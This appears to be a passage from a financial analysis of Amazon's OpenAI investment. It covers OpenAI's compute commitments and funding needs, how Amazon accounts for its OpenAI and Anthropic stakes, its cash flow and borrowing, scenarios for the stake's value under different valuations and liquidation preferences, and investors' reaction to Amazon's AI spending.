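There was no public sign of unused capacity at AWS in 2026. But most of OpenAI's Trainium capacity will arrive in 2027 or later, so it is too early to tell whether it will be fully used. Amazon plans to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027, and Jassy expects AWS's revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If the capacity arrived on time but revenue fell well short of his forecast, customers would probably be using less than Amazon had planned for. An early write-down of AI chips would be another sign of unused capacity.

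Amazon could limit the damage by renting OpenAI's unused Trainium capacity to other AWS customers. It also intends to offer the chips outside AWS by the end of 2027, according to 鲍. Both would help only if other companies still needed the computing, and a general fall in demand for AI would hurt those companies at the same time as OpenAI.

OpenAI has not announced any cut to its AWS contracts, and the only public change so far made them larger. The evidence on its other commitments is less clear. Mentat, a news aggregator, puts OpenAI's planned spending on computing at about $600 billion through 2030. That is much less than $1.4 trillion, but it covers fewer years. Tunguz's schedule has $580 billion in 2028 to 2030 alone, so a total of $600 billion through 2030 would mean OpenAI is spending somewhat less, or later, than he assumed. His schedule is an estimate, so the difference does not prove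 that OpenAI has renegotiated anything.

OpenAI may also have written flexibility into its contracts from the start. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January that "capital is committed in tranches against real demand", as SiliconANGLE reported. If the AWS contracts work this way, OpenAI could slow its spending without breaking them, which would make the $138 billion a less reliable forecast for Amazon.

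The evidence that OpenAI **depends on new investor money** is much stronger. Its revenue covers less than half its costs, so investors are indirectly paying part of its AWS bill. The dependence is falling, since OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue shrank by more than a quarter between the second and third quarters. But its total adjusted loss grew by $800 million, and OpenAI expects to need outside money for years.

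Investors committed about $137 billion to OpenAI in 2026 up to November 12, including Amazon's $50 billion. That is about half of the $278 billion that OpenAI expects to need through 2030. OpenAI had some cash before this year, but it will probably still have to raise or borrow more than $100 billion. The November round raised less than OpenAI first sought. If investors are still reluctant in 2027, OpenAI may have to cut its spending on computing just as its Trainium purchases from Amazon are due to grow.

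## Valuing the stake in Amazon's accounts

Amazon counts OpenAI's payments for computing as revenue. It records its OpenAI shares as an investment, under different rules. The shares' recorded value can stay the same for months and then jump by billions of dollars, which changes Amazon's reported profit without bringing in any cash.

### How Amazon records the shares

In its April 10-Q, Amazon listed the OpenAI shares among its equity investments in private companies. US accounting rules let a company record such shares at the price it paid, because they have no quoted market price. Amazon then changes the recorded value in only two situations:

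- OpenAI sells the same or similar shares at a different price. Amazon adjusts the value of its own shares up or down accordingly.
- Amazon concludes that the shares are impaired, meaning that they have lost value, for example because OpenAI is running out of cash. Amazon then writes them down, even if nobody has traded any.

Fast growth at OpenAI therefore does not raise the recorded value until someone pays more for the shares.

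Amazon reports these gains and losses under "Other income (expense), net", so they affect net income but not operating income. Operating income is therefore the better guide to how Amazon's own businesses are doing.

Amazon classes the adjustments as Level 3 measurements, the category that depends most on a company's own assumptions. For example, if OpenAI's newest shares carried better rights than the Series C stock, Amazon would have to estimate how much of the higher price was for those rights.

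Amazon did not give a separate value for its OpenAI shares in April, but it almost certainly recorded them at cost. The category that includes them stood at $48.1 billion on March 31, and $32.0 billion of that was Anthropic preferred stock. The remaining $16.1 billion is close to the $15 billion Amazon had just paid for the OpenAI shares. OpenAI had not yet sold shares at a higher price, so on the same basis the stake would have been valued at $28.7 billion at the end of June and $50 billion at the end of September.

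### The $53.4 billion gain came from Anthropic

Amazon reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, more than three times the $18.2 billion of a year earlier. The total included $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Without that income, net income would have been about $22 billion, assuming the 24% tax rate implied by Amazon's first-quarter accounts.

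Amazon accounts for its nonvoting preferred stock in Anthropic under the same rules as its OpenAI shares, so it raises the stock's recorded value when Anthropic sells stock at a higher price. Such increases made up most of a $12.3 billion gain in the first quarter. Anthropic then raised money in May at a valuation of almost $1 trillion.

Amazon accounts for its convertible notes from Anthropic under different rules. It estimates their value every quarter but keeps the gains out of its profit until the notes convert. When some converted in the first quarter, Amazon moved a $4.5 billion gain into its profit, although part of that gain may have occurred in earlier quarters. Amazon had paid $8 billion for its Anthropic stock and notes, which it valued at $74.2 billion at the end of March.

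The second-quarter gain came mainly from the higher price of Anthropic's shares, while Amazon was still buying OpenAI shares at the February price. The gain is therefore no evidence that the OpenAI investment had made a profit.

Amazon also received no cash from the gain, and would receive some only by selling shares. In its cash flow statement, it therefore subtracts the non-operating gains from its $62.6 billion of net income.

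Paper gains also distort comparisons with later periods. In the third quarter, Amazon's operating income rose 61% to $28.1 billion, but its net income fell slightly to $20.7 billion, mainly because the same quarter of 2025 had included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic.

### How Amazon paid for the shares

The $50 billion equals about 12 weeks of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. Amazon raised that plan from $200 billion to $220 billion in July, after spending $128 billion in 2025, as D'Innocenzio reported. It spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter and expects to spend significantly more in 2027, according to 鲍. By the end of September it had spent about $172 billion, so it will exceed the plan unless spending drops by more than a third in the fourth quarter.

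Amazon calculates free cash flow as cash from operations minus its spending on property and equipment, net of proceeds from equipment sales and incentives. In the 12 months to September 30, free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion. This measure excludes share purchases, which Amazon reports with acquisitions on a separate line of its cash flow statement. Amazon made all its OpenAI payments within those 12 months, so including them would have lowered the figure to minus $92.4 billion.

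Leaving them out is normal, because free cash flow is meant to show what a business generates after paying for its equipment. But anyone who wants to know how much Amazon has to borrow must count the share purchases too. The first half of 2026 shows the difference:

| Amazon's cash, January to June 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $71.4 billion |
| Property and equipment, net | −$96.3 billion |
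| Free cash flow | −$24.9 billion |
| Acquisitions and private investments, including $28.7 billion for OpenAI | −$39.8 billion |
| Shortfall after both | −$64.7 billion |
| New long-term debt | $67.0 billion |

The new debt was slightly larger than the shortfall, so Amazon in effect borrowed to fund the part of its data centers and AI investments that cash from its operations did not cover. No one can say which dollars went to OpenAI. Amazon had $143.1 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March, so it could have paid without borrowing.

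At an interest rate of 4%, borrowing $50 billion would cost Amazon $2 billion a year. While OpenAI is losing money, it is unlikely to pay dividends that would offset this.

### What the stake is worth at different valuations

Amazon breaks even at the March valuation of $852 billion. The table shows what its 72.7 million shares are worth at that valuation and three others. The first three rows are based on the March share count, and the last is based on the estimated share price in OpenAI's November round.

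| OpenAI's valuation | Price per share | Amazon's stake | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | $484 | $35.2 billion | −$14.8 billion |
| $852 billion | $688 | $50.0 billion | None |
| $1 trillion | $807 | $58.7 billion | $8.7 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | About $997 | About $72.5 billion | About $22.5 billion |

A headline valuation can overstate the gain if it includes new money. For example, if OpenAI lists at $1 trillion and $60 billion of that is cash from newly issued shares, the existing shares are worth $940 billion. Amazon's stake is then worth about $55.2 billion, not $58.7 billion.

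These calculations treat every share as equally valuable. That is reasonable when OpenAI is doing well, but preferred stock can be worth much more than common stock when a company fails or its owners sell it cheaply.

### What preferred stock changes in a bad outcome

Preferred shareholders usually have a liquidation preference, the right to be repaid first. The terms of Amazon's preference are not public. The most common version lets an investor take either its original investment or the value of its shares after conversion into common stock.

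Suppose Amazon has this version and another company buys OpenAI for $600 billion. Amazon's shares would bring in $35.2 billion if converted into common stock, so Amazon would claim its original $50 billion instead. The price would probably be high enough to pay all investors who made the same choice.

In a collapse, the preference would matter even more. Suppose OpenAI has $100 billion left after repaying its lenders. As an ordinary shareholder, Amazon would get about $5.9 billion. If the investors in the $122 billion March round were paid first, Amazon would get 41%, or $41 billion. If holders of another $60 billion of older preferred stock had equal priority, Amazon's share would fall to about $27 billion.

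The preference would normally not help Amazon if OpenAI went public at $600 billion, because Amazon's preferred stock would convert into common stock. That stock would be worth about $35.2 billion before dilution from any new shares. Some late-stage investors negotiate for extra shares in case a company lists below the price they paid, but Amazon is not known to have such a term.

The preference could also affect Amazon's accounts before a listing. If OpenAI sold common stock at a valuation of $600 billion, Amazon could argue that its preferred shares were worth more than the common shares and record a loss of less than $14.8 billion.

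### After a listing

Once OpenAI's shares trade on an exchange, Amazon would have to revalue its holding at the market price every quarter. At $1,000 a share, a 10% move in the price would change Amazon's pre-tax profit by about $7.3 billion.

Amazon recorded a gain of $11.8 billion on its stake in Rivian, an electric vehicle maker, in the quarter when Rivian went public in late 2021, and a loss of $7.6 billion in the next quarter.

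Amazon expects a customary lock-up, which would prevent it from selling its shares immediately after OpenAI's IPO. Lock-ups often last 180 days. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), so a 180-day lock-up would end in the second half of that year.

US accounting rules do not allow a discount for a lock-up of this kind. Amazon would therefore report the full market value of shares it could not yet sell, and the price could fall before the lock-up ended.

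Even after the lock-up, Amazon would probably have to sell gradually, because offering 72.7 million shares at once would push down the price. As a major supplier, Amazon may also have confidential information about OpenAI's plans, in which case insider trading law would limit when it could sell.

### What buyers have paid since the March round

In August, OpenAI bought back almost $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at the $852 billion valuation, according to Darth Sahara's *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* (2026). The price is weak evidence of the company's value because OpenAI was the only buyer. The employees' alternative was to wait for a listing, so some may have accepted a low price to get cash sooner. If OpenAI canceled the roughly 10 million shares it bought, the purchase raised Amazon's stake by about 0.05 percentage points.

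By September, outside investors were offering to invest at a much higher valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026). Sam Altman had just ruled out a listing in 2026. He called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public, citing safety and alignment work, according to Stan's *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (2026).

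OpenAI found too little interest at a $1.4 trillion valuation and accepted $1.25 trillion for its November round, EconoTimes reported. The round was still open on December 1.

The November price is about 45% above what Amazon paid per share. It is the best available evidence of OpenAI's value, because investors paid it in cash after rejecting a higher price. OpenAI's business had also improved. Its president, Greg Brockman, said growth slowed in the first half of the year and picked up after the GPT-5.6 Sol model launched in June, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

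But the new investors bought only about 1.2% of the company, and OpenAI struggled to sell even that much. Amazon owns almost five times as many shares and might not find buyers for all of them at the same price. The names of the investors and the rights attached to their shares are not public. Deutscher listed Microsoft as a possible participant, and a buyer that also does business with OpenAI may have reasons to pay more than a purely financial investor.

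Amazon will probably raise the recorded value of its stake in the fourth quarter because of the round. If it treats the new shares as similar to its own, it will report a pre-tax gain of about $22.5 billion, or about $17 billion after tax. The higher value would also increase any later reported loss. If OpenAI then failed completely, Amazon would write off about $72.5 billion, although it had paid $50 billion.

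Anthropic went public in November, so Amazon's fourth-quarter profit may also include a large gain or loss on its Anthropic stake. Readers will need the notes to the accounts to separate this from any gain or loss on the OpenAI stake.

### How investors reacted to Amazon's spending

Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading on October 29, when the company published its third-quarter results, even though AWS had its fastest growth in nearly five years. The headline of Herrera's *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (2026) attributed the fall to AI spending. D'Innocenzio also mentioned disappointing sales and a cautious holiday-season forecast, so the spending explains only part of the fall.

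Andy Jassy defended the plan by calling AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and saying that Amazon could afford it. He expects the spending to eventually increase free cash flow permanently, but investors won't know for years whether it will.

The fall is weak evidence of what investors think of the OpenAI stake. The negative free cash flow that worried them includes none of the $50 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had also reported heavy spending on data centers and weaker growth than analysts expected, and its shares fell sharply on the same day.
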